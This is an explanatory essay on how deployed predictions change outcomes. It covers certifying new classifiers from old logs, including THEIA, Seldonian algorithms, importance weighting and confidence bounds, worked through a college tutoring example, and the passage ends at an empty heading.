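The squared terms match only if b = 3, which makes a = 2. By assumption, the features' direct effect on the outcomes is linear, so the curve in the outcomes must have come through the predictions.

The general result covers outcomes that are the sum of a direct part and a multiple of the prediction. The direct part must come from a known family of functions, such as the linear ones, and the old model must not be a multiple of any function in that family. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such a model overparameterised. They expect this condition to hold often, because modern machine-learning models tend to be very complex and there is no particular reason for a prediction's effects to resemble the direct effects of the features.

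I would be an easy condition to get wrong, though.

The same records also fit R = 5x + 3x² with no effect of predictions. Only the assumption that the direct relationship between features and outcome is linear rules this out, and the log cannot confirm that assumption. A model trained to predict the outcome may have learned a curve because the direct relationship is curved, and the method would then attribute an effect of the features to the predictions.

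### What a cut-off reveals

Logged data can also reveal what a prediction causes when the classifier outputs a category rather than a number. Suppose the college gives a placement test and flags everyone who scores below 50 for tutoring. Without tutoring, the dropout rate falls steadily from 50% at a score of 0 to 10% at a score of 100. Tutoring lowers it by 20 percentage points. In the log, the dropout rate then falls to 10% just below the cut-off, jumps to 30% just above it, and falls again as scores rise further. Students who score 49 and 51 are nearly alike except that only the first group gets tutoring, so the jump measures how tutoring affects their dropout rate. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if something else changes at the same score, for instance if the college also gives a scholarship to everyone who reaches 50.

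Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that logged data can reveal a prediction's effect on everyone, not only those near the cut-off, if the features vary continuously and the effects are separable. Effects are separable when the outcome is a smooth function of the features plus a term that depends only on the prediction, so a flag changes the outcome by the same amount for every student. The analyst can then measure the jump in outcomes at the cut-off and apply it to all students.

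Separability is a strong assumption. Students who score 90 have a dropout rate of 14% without tutoring, so a reduction of 20 points would give them an impossible rate of −6%. Separability also fails in the college with two types of student, where tutoring helps one type and hurts the other. Without separability, the college can learn from its log how tutoring affects students who score close to 50, but very little about how it affects those who score 90, since no student with such a score ever got tutoring. The college that flags by type alone can learn even less, because it has no students just above or below a cutoff.

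*Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) gives a general way to find where a log is informative. The method averages the probability of a positive recommendation over a small ball around a person's features, then lets the ball shrink. The effect at that point is identifiable exactly when the limit of this average is strictly between 0 and 1. With a cut-off rule, this happens only at the cut-off. The method concerns the effect on people whose treatment depends on the recommendation, so it still works if staff sometimes override the recommendation.

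Narita and Yata applied this method to US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government used a formula to decide which hospitals were eligible. In a simple regression, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in hospital, which would suggest that the money increased capacity. When Narita and Yata used the formula's boundary to separate the effect of the money from differences between hospitals, their estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million, and they concluded that the funding had little or no effect. These estimates are much better evidence than the simple regression, but they come from hospitals near the boundary and may not hold for those that qualified easily.

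### Tests on census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on partly artificial data. They took the features of 195,665 people in California from a 2018 census survey and trained an "old" model to predict income. They trained a "new" model on randomly shuffled incomes so that its predictions would be very different. They then used a formula to generate outcomes that depended on both the features and the prediction. Finally, they checked whether an ordinary learning method, given the old model's predictions as an extra feature, could forecast outcomes under the new model.

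When the old model was linear and deterministic, including its logged predictions as a feature made the forecasts worse than leaving them out. The old predictions were almost identical to the direct part of the formula, so the learning method attributed the whole outcome to them. This caused large errors under the new model, even when the true effect of predictions was weak. Including logged predictions as a feature is therefore not a safe default.

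Adding random noise to the old model's predictions, giving the model squared terms, and rounding its output to four values each solved the problem. In every case, the method that used predictions did about as well as one trained on data from the new model's deployment. Even a little noise was enough when there were 200,000 records. With 5,000 records, the errors grew and became more variable as the new model differed more from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using such forecasts for small, gradual updates rather than a big change.

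The researchers themselves wrote the formula for the outcomes, and in the main experiments it met the conditions of their theorems. In further tests, they had the learning method fit the wrong kind of formula, and accuracy remained good until the old and new predictions were no longer correlated. The experiments are good evidence that ordinary methods can find the effect of predictions when it is identifiable, but they can't show whether a particular college's students meet the conditions.

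### What many records leave out

All of this requires the log to include the predictions, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that public benchmark datasets rarely do. A college that deleted its flags could reconstruct them if the old classifier was deterministic and the college had kept both it and the features as they were at the time. If the classifier drew its flags at random, the college could not recover them, even if it knew the probabilities. Logged predictions are useful for checking past systems as well as planning new ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that an evaluation of the Wisconsin early-warning system used this approach to test whether the system's predictions had changed outcomes. If the system worked, predicting that a student would drop out should have made that student less likely to do so.

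Outcomes are often missing too. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court sees whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gave this problem its name, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of it. In one, the label exists but nobody sees it, as when a patient has a disease but never gets tested. In the other, there is no label, as when a person never gets a loan and so can neither repay it nor default on it.

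A model that is stricter than the past decision-makers is easier to check against logged data than a more lenient one. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from consulting work on small loans, where loan officers had made the past decisions. Suppose the officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. If a new model would approve 500 of those 600 and nobody else, the bank can check it by counting the defaults among the 500. This works even if the officers relied on impressions they never wrote down, as long as repayment depends on getting the loan and not on who approved it. But if the model would also approve 100 of the people the officers refused, the log doesn't show how many of those 100 would repay, and the number could be anywhere from none to all of them.

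Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and let the algorithm detain some of them, until it releases the same share as a stricter judge. They then compare how many defendants fail to appear under the algorithm and under the stricter judge. The comparison is fair only if the judges handle similar cases, and it cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge did.

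Liu and colleagues (2025) report that testing credit models only on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of the models' accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole. Retraining on approved cases can make matters worse, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a deliberately extreme example. Every applicant would repay. One tenth have the feature value x = 1 and the rest have x = −1. The model's only setting is a number θ between 0 and some maximum, and a higher θ means it predicts more strongly that the first group will repay and the second will default. With complete data, the best setting is 0, which treats everyone alike. But at any setting above 0, the bank lends only to the first group. They all repay, so retraining pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model ends up giving nine tenths of applicants,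 all of whom would repay, a 0.7% chance of repaying.

The example depends on a model too simple to represent everyone repaying. It still shows that the damage can occur without performativity, because nobody's behaviour changes. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training classifiers against the worst-case values of the missing labels.

Data on a downstream effect need not have this gap. A refused applicant has no repayment record but does have a savings rate two years later, which the bank could measure if it followed up people who are no longer its customers. Even then, it would need some variation in its past decisions to learn how a loan affects savings.

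### Do the predictions matter at all?

An organisation may first want to know whether its predictions affect the outcome at all. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for this called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). The organisation flips a coin to give each person one of two predictions, acts on it, and records the outcome. It then compares how common the outcome is in the two groups, using a standard statistical test such as the chi-squared test. The test detects an effect if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. The coin flip is needed because a classifier is designed to separate people who differ, so the groups it creates would have different outcomes even if nobody acted on the predictions.

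Gower-Winter and Krempl also estimate how many people the test needs. If the outcome occurs at rates p₀ and p₁ in the two groups, the number per group is

N = 3.84 × s(2 − s) / (2d²),

where s is p₀ + p₁, d is the difference between the rates, and 3.84 is the value that the chi-squared statistic must reach. For type A students, with dropout rates of 10% and 30%, this gives 31 students per group. For type B, with 40% and 30%, it gives 175. For the whole college it gives 613, because the benefit to one type partly cancels the harm to the other and leaves overall rates of 25% and 30%.

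These numbers are too low for a reliable test. The formula gives the size at which a typical sample only just reaches the required value, so a test of that size would miss a real effect about half the time. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect, the college would need about twice as many students.

Cancellation can also hide an effect completely. If tutoring raised type B's dropout rate by 20 points instead of 10, the overall rate would be 30% with or without tutoring, and the effect would stay hidden however many students the data covered. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge this. Their test assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. Where it isn't, a positive result is still evidence of an effect, but a negative one does not show that predictions are harmless. The college could test each type separately if it knew the types in advance.

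In simulations based on six public datasets, including medical, census and loan records, the test's results largely matched the formula. Gower-Winter and Krempl also compared it with an earlier method that tracks changes in a deployed model's true positive rate (the share of actual positive cases it identifies). OPAB detected effects more consistently with a tenth of the data, but the researchers had to rebuild the earlier method from its written description and may not have reproduced it exactly.

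The researchers found no real dataset designed for the purpose, so they used records from a Japanese online fashion shop, ZOZOTOWN, that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that it was detected in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 records and 52% of samples of 100,000. Detection improved when the researchers balanced the sample by discarding most of the records without clicks, but clicks are rare, so a shop would have to collect a far larger log to do this.

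Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations of outcome rates that a test of a given size cannot reliably tell apart. Every test has such a region, and it can include effects that matter. By the formula, distinguishing a dropout rate of 29% from one of 30% requires about 16,000 students in each group. A college with 1,000 new students a year would take 32 years to enrol them and two more to learn whether the last ones dropped out. In a national system with a million students, the same difference would mean 10,000 dropouts. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that where effects are this small, and random predictions are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to deploy a model at all unless another method can determine its effect.

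## How can a new classifier be certified from an old one's logs?

If the old classifier flagged students partly at random, the college's log contains the information needed to work out a candidate's effect on dropout. But the log is finite, so the college needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough. THEIA, an algorithm by Weber and colleagues, provides one. It splits the log into a search part and a test part. It uses the search part to pick one accurate classifier that seems likely to meet the college's limit on dropout, and the test part to calculate an upper bound on the dropout rate under that classifier. If the bound is within the limit, THEIA returns the classifier. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found.

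### Where the method comes from

Thomas and colleagues proposed this two-part design in 2019 as a general recipe for Seldonian algorithms. In one example, they predicted the grades of 43,303 university students in Brazil from entrance exam scores. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian version kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with about 95% confidence. This limit was fairly easy to check because anyone with past students' grades can calculate the errors a new model would have made.

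In another example, closer to the college's problem, the algorithm adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, under the constraint that low blood sugar must not become more common. The effects of a new dosing rule can't be read directly from records made under an old one, so Thomas and colleagues estimated them by importance weighting. A standard algorithm that penalised low blood sugar still often proposed rules that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

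Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, applied the recipe to logs that record one decision per case and its result. Their algorithm, RobinHood, lets users define fairness themselves and limit the chance that it returns a solution that violates their definition. They tested it on tutoring, loans and predictions of reoffending.

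In 2022, Weber and colleagues extended the approach to classifiers with an algorithm called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness). ELF uses the logged labels to make the classifier accurate and the logged downstream effects to constrain it. THEIA is essentially the same algorithm under a new name. Its proofs differ mainly in wording and in treating lower values of the effect as better.

### Reweighting the log

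The old classifier flags 60% of type A students and the candidate would flag 90%, so importance weighting counts each flagged type A student in the log 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times. The old classifier leaves 40% of type A students unflagged and the candidate would leave 10%, so each unflagged one counts 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 times. The weights are reversed for type B, where unflagged students count 1.5 times and flagged students 0.25 times.

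This table applies the weights to 2,000 students whose results happen to match the true dropout rates exactly.

| | Students | Dropouts | Weight | Weighted dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, flagged | 600 | 60 | 1.5 | 90 |
| Type A, not flagged | 400 | 120 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Type B, flagged | 400 | 160 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Type B, not flagged | 600 | 180 | 1.5 | 270 |
| Total | 2,000 | 520 | | 430 |

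The last column shows what the college could expect if it used the candidate on 2,000 students. For example, the candidate would flag 900 of the 1,000 type A students, and 10% of those, or 90, would drop out. Dividing the 430 expected dropouts by 2,000 gives the candidate's true dropout rate, 21.5%, which the college gets without using the candidate on anyone.

In a real log, the counts would differ from these by chance, and so would the estimate. But the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many possible logs is the true value. To prove this, let r(x, y, ŷ) be the average logged effect for people with features x, label y and prediction ŷ. The average weighted effect is then

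E[weight × R] = Σ Pr(x, y) β(x, ŷ) × [π(x, ŷ) / β(x, ŷ)] × r(x, y, ŷ)

= Σ Pr(x, y) π(x, ŷ) r(x, y, ŷ)

= E[R(π)],

where the sums run over all combinations of features, label and prediction. To get the average for one group, such as type B students, the college uses only that group's records and the same proof applies.

The proof relies on three assumptions:

- **The prediction depends only on the recorded features.** The first line uses β(x, ŷ) as the chance of each prediction, whatever the person's label. Hidden confounding would make this wrong.
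- **There is overlap.** Without it, the second line leaves out part of the candidate's effect.
- **A prediction has the same effect whichever classifier makes it.** The last line treats the logged effects r as the effects the candidate's predictions would have.

Weber and colleagues consider overlap easy to satisfy, because many standard classifiers give every label a probability above zero. These probabilities satisfy overlap only if the institution draws each prediction at random from them. If it always uses the most likely label, the classifier is deterministic in practice.

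On the last assumption, Weber and colleagues point out that a loan applicant is affected by whether the loan is approved, not by which kind of model predicted repayment. But the assumption can fail when a service has limited capacity. If a candidate flagged twice as many students and the college hired no extra tutors, flagged students would attend more crowded sessions than those in the log did. The candidate here avoids this problem because it flags half of all students, as the old classifier did.

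### From an estimate to an upper bound

Suppose the college fixed its limit of 26% in advance. (A limit calculated from the same log would have its own chance error.) The estimate of 21.5% is below the limit, but it might be low by luck. THEIA therefore adds a safety margin, calculated in one of two ways.

One is Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any independent values that are certain to lie between two known numbers, a and b. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true average is no higher than

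U = sample average + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of people in the test part. In the college, a weighted effect can be no lower than 0 and no higher than 1.5. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 students in the test part, the margin is 1.5 × √(3.00/4,000), or 4.1 percentage points. The bound is then about 25.6%, so the candidate passes. With 1,000 students, the margin grows to 5.8 points and the bound to about 27.3%, so the college gets No Solution Found for the same candidate with the same estimate.

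Both results assume that the estimate is exactly 21.5%. Because the estimate will vary by chance, the candidate would pass about 64% of the time with 2,000 students and 20% of the time with 1,000. The candidate would have a 90% chance of passing if the test part contained about 3,000 students. Weber and colleagues put 40% of the data in the test part in their experiments, and with that split the college would need a log of 7,500 students.

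Raising confidence from 95% to 99% (cutting δ from 5% to 1%) takes only about 54% more students for the same margin, whereas halving the margin takes four times as many. The size of the weights matters as much as the margin does. If the candidate gave some students a 95% chance of a flag where the old classifier gave them 5%, their weight would be 19 instead of 1.5, and the college would need about 160 times as many students to get the same margin. Weber and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because classifiers that differ too much from the old one tend to fail the test.

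Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it has to hold even in the worst case, where half the values are 0 and the other half 1.5. The other method, based on Student's t-test, uses the spread that the data actually show:

U = sample average + t × s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the weighted effects, and t is about 1.65 for large samples when δ is 5%. In the college, s is about 0.48. The bound is then 23.3% with 2,000 students and 24.0% with 1,000, so the candidate now passes in both cases.

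The t bound is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). This is usually close to true for large samples, but rare cases with large weights can make the bound badly wrong. For example, a different college might have an old classifier that flagged one student in ten at random and a candidate that flags everyone. If a tenth of flagged students drop out, the candidate's true dropout rate is 10%. In the log, 1% of students are flagged dropouts with a weight of 10, and everyone else contributes zero. A test part of 100 students has a 37% chance of containing no flagged dropouts. In that case the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the t bound is also zero, and the candidate passes any limit the college might set. The Hoeffding bound for the same data would be 122%, which is too high to be useful but is still above the true rate.

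Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. They accept that these algorithms are useful, since the t-test is common even in high-risk medical research, but warn against reclassifying one as Seldonian simply by assuming that the average is normally distributed. THEIA's guarantee makes this assumption when it uses the t bound, as it did in all of Weber and colleagues' experiments. By the 2019 standard, only the Hoeffding version of THEIA is fully Seldonian.

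### Choosing which classifier to test

THEIA tests only one classifier, which it chooses by scoring each candidate on the search part of the log, with lower scores being better. It estimates the candidate's downstream effect by importance weighting and predicts the upper bound that the test would produce. If the predicted bound is within the limit, the score is the candidate's prediction error. Otherwise, the score is the largest prediction error of any classifier plus the amount by which the predicted bound exceeds the limit. Classifiers predicted to fail the test therefore rank behind those predicted to pass.

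THEIA searches for the lowest cost with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a classifier's settings and builds on those that help. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticises RobinHood's similar trial-and-error search as hard to use on large datasets with many features.

A classifier that comes out best among thousands on the search part probably did so partly by luck, so it is likely to do worse on the test part. To allow for this, THEIA doubles the safety margin when it predicts the bound. Weber and colleagues took this doubling from earlier Seldonian algorithms, and they say its basis is empirical. The doubling affects how often THEIA finds a solution but not whether the guarantee holds.

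Suppose the college considers only classifiers that give every student at least a 10% chance of each prediction, so that the next log will be informative too. With 2,000 students in the test part, the doubled Hoeffding margin for the candidate is 8.2 points, which makes its predicted bound 29.7%. Ignoring chance errors in the search part, no other classifier has a lower predicted bound. THEIA therefore predicts that every classifier will fail and selects this one because its predicted bound is the lowest. The candidate passes the test because the margin is not doubled there, which lowers its bound to 25.6%.

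With more data, THEIA can select for accuracy, which in this college raises the dropout rate. Suppose again that 30% of type A students and 60% of type B students fail the mid-term. Each extra percentage point of dropout then comes with two extra points of accuracy. With 20,000 students in the test part, THEIA would predict that many classifiers will pass and would choose the most accurate of them. That classifier flags about 74% of type A students and 26% of type B. Its accuracy is 43% instead of 38%, but its dropout rate is 23.9% instead of 21.5%. With still more data, the dropout rate would rise towards 26%.

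THEIA is doing what the college asked, which was to find the most accurate classifier that keeps dropout within a set limit. If the college wants dropout to be as low as possible, Weber and colleagues suggest setting a stricter limit. THEIA can also optimize for goals other than accuracy.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof of the guarantee begins after THEIA has chosen its candidate. The candidate is now fixed, and its g, the amount by which its average effect exceeds the limit, is a fixed number. The students in the test part played no role in the choice, so their weighted effects minus the limit are independent values whose true average is g. THEIA calculates an upper bound U on g, which is too low with probability at most δ:

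Pr(g > U) ≤ δ.

THEIA fails only if it returns a classifier with g above zero. It returns a classifier only when U is at most zero, so g exceeds U in every failure. The probability of failure is therefore at most δ. This holds for any candidate the search part produces, so it also holds on average over all possible search parts.

The proof would not hold if THEIA chose and tested the candidate on the same students. Suppose the college compares 20 classifiers, each with a true dropout rate just above 26% and a 5% chance of passing by luck. If their results were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that the chance of error can be as high as δ times the number of possible solutions, up to 100%. A classifier with adjustable settings has an enormous number of possible versions, so a bound calculated on the search part would guarantee almost nothing.

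The same problem arises if the college gets No Solution Found, changes the candidate and tests it on the same students again, because the new candidate then depends on the result of the first test. A second attempt needs new test data, and even then each attempt adds its own chance of error.

### Several limits at once

The college may want to protect each type of student as well as limit overall dropout. This table shows the bounds for a test part of 2,000 students, 1,000 of each type, when the estimates equal the true rates.

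| | All students | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 26% | 18% | 34% |
| Estimate for the candidate | 21.5% | 12% | 31% |
| Hoeffding bound | 25.6% | 17.8% | 36.8% |
| t bound | 23.3% | 13.9% | 33.9% |

With t bounds, the candidate passes all three tests. With Hoeffding bounds, it fails the test for type B, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found even though the candidate is good for both types. The college would need about 3,750 type B students in the test part to bring that bound down to 34%. Too little data on a small group can therefore block a classifier that would benefit everyone. Weber and colleagues defend this behaviour because it stops the algorithm from favouring large groups at the expense of groups with little data.

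Extra limits make it harder to find a solution but do not weaken the guarantee. THEIA returns a candidate only if it passes every test, so with two limits at 5% each, the combined chance of failure stays at 5%. Weber and colleagues prove the guarantee for each limit separately, which by itself would allow a combined chance of 10%.

The chance of returning a classifier that breaks any limit is at most the largest δ, however many limits there are. A candidate that breaks the limit for type B can reach the college only if it passes the type B test by mistake, which has a probability of at most 5% whatever happens in the other tests. If the candidate breaks several limits, it has to pass several tests by mistake, which is no more likely than passing one of them by mistake. If it breaks none, returning it is not a failure.

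### Will it ever find a solution?

Weber and colleagues also prove that THEIA is consistent, so with a large enough log it will almost certainly find a suitable classifier if one exists. This result needs three conditions beyond those of the guarantee:

- At least one classifier meets the limit with some room to spare.
- Similar classifiers have similar costs.
- A classifier's measured errors approach its true error rate as the data grow.

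As the log grows, the safety margins shrink towards zero, and both the predicted bound and the test's bound approach the true g. Eventually the classifier with room to spare is predicted to pass, so THEIA no longer picks one predicted to fail. THEIA requires the predicted bound to be slightly below the limit, so the candidate it picks also has some room to spare and passes once there is enough test data.

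The condition that similar classifiers have similar costs is there because the number of possible classifiers is infinite. Without it, each classifier's estimate could converge as the log grows, yet at any given log size some classifier could still look much better than it is. When the condition holds, checking a suitably spread-out selection of classifiers is enough to cover the rest.

If the college set its limit at 20%, no classifier would have room to spare. Only the classifier that flags exactly the type A students would meet the limit, and its dropout rate is exactly 20%. Any safety margin would put the bound above the limit, and more data would not solve the problem. The theorem also doesn't give the number of students the college needs, which depends on the room to spare, the weights and the choice of bound.

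### What "without a model" means

Weber and colleagues emphasise that THEIA needs no model of how predictions cause their effects. In the college, nobody has to work out that tutoring helps type A and hurts type B, because the weighted average comes out right whatever the effects are, even if they differ for every student. A bank using the earlier lending approach would instead need an accurate model of how loans change credit scores.

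The college doesn't need a causal model because the old classifier flagged students at random, with known probabilities that depended on their features. Among students with the same features, this was in effect a small randomised trial. The college can use the probabilities to adjust the results for a candidate classifier that would flag students at different rates.

Knowing how often each type was flagged is not enough. Suppose that tutoring has no effect on type A students and that 60% of them are keen. Keen students drop out at a rate of 10% and the others at 30%, whether or not they get tutoring. An adviser flags exactly the keen ones. For type A, the log looks the same as the original one, with 60% flagged, a dropout rate of 10% among them and 30% among the rest. If the college used 0.6 and 0.4 as propensities, it would estimate a dropout rate of 12% for type A under the candidate. The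 true rate would still be 18%, because tutoring has no effect. More data would shrink the safety margin but leave the estimate near 12%.

Weber and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the organisation knows the old classifier's true probabilities. But that is a causal assumption, since it means that nothing else influenced who got which prediction. The assumption that a prediction has the same effect whichever classifier makes it is also causal. The college also has to assume that a student's results do not depend on which other students get flagged. Weber and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the college collected the data, which is harder to assume when the effects take years to measure.

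Working without a model also has a drawback. A college with a correct model of tutoring could predict what would happen to students whom the old classifier never flagged. THEIA cannot do this, because it only reweights results the college has already seen.

### Limits on other things than the average

The college might want dropout rates to be similar for both types of student. The constraint would then be

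g(π) = |E[R(π) | type A] − E[R(π) | type B]| − ε ≤ 0,

where ε is the largest acceptable gap. Weber and colleagues propose to handle it with a technique from Metevier and colleagues, which calculates a range for each average and then combines the ranges. If type A's rate is between 5% and 19% and type B's is between 24% and 38%, the gap can be no larger than 38 − 5 = 33 points. These are the Hoeffding ranges for 1,000 students of each type when the four ends of the ranges share a δ of 5%. The estimated gap is only 19 points, so the college would need far more data to certify a gap close to the estimate. The same technique works for other constraints that combine averages by simple arithmetic.

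A limit on the gap alone would be a poor safeguard. A classifier that flags nobody gives both types a dropout rate of 30%, which eliminates the gap but makes type A much worse off than under the old classifier. The college would also have to limit each type's dropout rate.

Some constraints need no reweighting. The college can check a candidate classifier's accuracy, or whether its false alarms are equally common in two groups, directly from the logged features and labels. Weber and colleagues show how to add such constraints, and their experiments required an accuracy of at least 75%.

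An average can also hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose the college measures R as the number of weeks of classes a student misses. Under one classifier every student misses one week, while under another 5% of students miss 20 weeks and the rest miss none. The average is one week in both cases. Conditional value at risk averages only over the worst-affected people, so for the worst 5% it is one week under the first classifier and 20 under the second. The median, the value for the person in the middle, is useful when some measurements may be wildly wrong, because a few such errors hardly change it.

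Importance weighting works for these measures too. To estimate the share of students who would miss at most three weeks under the candidate, the college replaces R with 1 for each logged student who missed at most three weeks and 0 for the rest, and takes the weighted average as before. Repeating this for every number of weeks gives the whole distribution, which the college can use to calculate the median or the average of the worst 5%. Weber and colleagues suggest combining THEIA with existing methods that put confidence bounds on such quantities. Certifying a limit on the worst 5% usually takes a much larger log than certifying a limit on the overall average, because it depends on far fewer students.

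## How well does this certification work, and what breaks it?

Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on two datasets. The first covers young people leaving foster care in the United States, and the classifier uses five features, including race, to predict whether each will have a full-time job. The second covers 250,000 loan applicants, and the classifier predicts whether each will be more than 90 days late on a payment. The new classifier's average effect had to be no worse than the old one's for each of two groups, which were White and Black youth in the first experiment and two age groups in the second. Each limit had a failure tolerance of 10%. The researchers ran 500 trials using the t bound, with 60% of the data in the search part and 40% in the test part.

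No classifier that THEIA returned broke either limit. The researchers compared THEIA with logistic regression, which aims only at accuracy, and with three kinds of method that enforce fairness rules such as demographic parity (Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and quasi-Seldonian algorithms). The table gives the results for foster care.

| | THEIA | Logistic regression, Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints | Quasi-Seldonian fairness methods |
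|---|---|---|---|
| Met both limits | always | never | never |
| Accuracy with little data | about 90% | slightly above 90% | slightly above 90% |
| Returned a classifier | only with enough data | always | often with less data than THEIA |

In 2022, Weber and colleagues reported that THEIA was 83% accurate with 1,000 records, while the other methods were above 90%. In a later run with more data, THEIA's accuracy caught up with that of the other methods.

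The main text of the 2025 paper reports that THEIA started returning classifiers for foster care with 3.1% of the available data, but a footnote gives about 1.5%. With 12.5% of the data, it returned one 90% of the time. The 2022 paper gives numbers of records instead, with no classifier returned below 1,000 records and one returned 91% of the time with 4,096. Those numbers match the 2025 main text if the full dataset has about 33,000 records, but 1.5% would then be only about 500 records, below the 1,000 in the 2022 paper.

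For loans, THEIA began returning classifiers with 0.1% of the data and always returned one with 0.4%. If the available data includes all 250,000 applicants, these shares are 250 and 1,000 records. With 250 records, the test part contains 100 people, divided between two age groups.

### Real people, simulated effects

The features in both experiments came from real people, but the researchers simulated the effects. In 2022 they also resampled the job labels so that employment depended on race as well as on the other features. Their formula for the effect of a prediction on a young person leaving care was

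R = −(αŶ + (1 − α)N).

Here Ŷ is 1 if the classifier predicts a job and 0 if not. N is random noise that averages 2 for White youth and 1 for Black youth, and α sets how much the predictions matter. The idea is that a person who seems likely to get a job is more likely to receive financial aid.

In simulation, the researchers could work out how each returned classifier would really affect people, which nobody can do from a real log. THEIA had no failures in 500 trials, a result with less than a 1% chance of occurring if its true failure rate were 1% or higher. So in this setting it did far better than the promised limit of 10%. The doubled safety margin in the search probably explains much of this, because it keeps most bad candidates from reaching the test. But that also means the experiments rarely challenged the test with bad candidates.

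The formula makes the problem easier than it looks. Since N does not depend on the prediction, the average effect on a group is

average R = −α × (share of the group predicted to get a job) − a constant.

A new classifier therefore meets both limits if it predicts jobs for at least as large a share of each race as the old one did. Predicting a job for everybody would meet them, so the only difficulty is staying accurate. A favourable prediction leaves nobody worse off, whereas in the college a flag hurts type B students. THEIA's proof covers effects that differ from person to person, so there is no particular reason to expect it to fail on them, but this experiment did not test such effects.

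The formula also suggests why the other methods failed. A method can achieve demographic parity by lowering one group's rate of favourable predictions, which breaks that group's limit. None of these methods uses the recorded effects, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that THEIA had no direct rival. The comparison is good evidence that ordinary fairness rules don't prevent this kind of harm, as Liu and colleagues had already argued for lending, but it isn't evidence that THEIA beats other ways of using the same log. A harder test would have compared THEIA with a regression that predicts R from the features and the prediction, or with importance weighting without a safety margin.

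In repeats of the foster-care experiment with α set to every tenth from 0 to 1, THEIA never broke a limit. With enough data, it returned classifiers at every value above 0, but less often as α fell, because small effects are hard to tell from noise. Accuracy also fell, from 95% to 90%, as α approached 0. At 0, every classifier has the same average effect as the old one, so none meets the limit with the margin that the consistency theorem requires.

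In the loan experiment, the benefit of extra income shrank as income rose, and the link between predictions and effects changed after the old classifier had collected its log. THEIA still met both limits. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that nothing changes, and no method that uses only the old log could meet its limits under every possible change. The paper doesn't give the formula for these effects or the size of the change, so it's hard to know how severe the test was.

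The code was not public when the 2025 paper appeared, though Weber and colleagues expected to release a library within months. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public release or independent replication.

### When nobody drew the predictions at random

THEIA's weights are correct only if the institution drew its predictions at random from the old classifier's probabilities. But *Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) notes that hospitals and courts typically don't randomise the predictions of their decision-support tools, since random alerts would undermine users' trust.

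The college could make a serious mistake if it overlooks this. Suppose its old classifier computes the usual probabilities, 0.6 for type A and 0.4 for type B, but staff flag every student whose probability is above 0.5. The log then contains only flagged type A students and unflagged type B students. If the college gives THEIA the computed probabilities as propensities, the overlap condition appears to hold.

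A classifier that flags exactly the type B students would never have made any of the logged predictions, so every record gets a weight of zero and the estimated dropout rate is 0%. The true rate is 35%, the worst possible. This is also the most accurate classifier, so THEIA would choose it. With 2,000 students in the test part, it would pass with either bound, and more data would not help.

Checking the average of the weights catches this mistake. With overlap and correct propensities, the weights average about 1 in a large log, and here they average 0. THEIA does not include this check, but any institution could add it.

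The same problem can arise after certification. A classifier that flags 45% of type A and 5% of type B leads to a dropout rate of 25.75%, within the limit of 26%. If staff then apply a cut-off of 0.5 to its probabilities, they flag nobody, and 30% of students drop out. The certificate covers the classifier only if the college draws predictions at random from its probabilities.

### When people trust one model more than another

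THEIA also assumes that a prediction has the same effect whichever classifier makes it. That is plausible if a computer acts on the prediction automatically. Chen and Oberst argue that the assumption can fail when people act on the prediction, because a model's performance influences how much its users trust it. A doctor who has seen many false alarms may ignore the next alarm, even if it is correct.

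At the college, the candidate predicts who will fail the mid-term less accurately than the old classifier (38% against 47%), so advisers might come to act on fewer of its flags. If they had arranged tutoring for every student the old classifier flagged but did so for only 40% of those the candidate flags, the dropout rate would be 26.6%, above the limit. The log would still give an estimate of about 21.5%, because it reflects how advisers treated the old classifier's flags. A larger log would make the college more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

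### An approximate bound and an estimated limit

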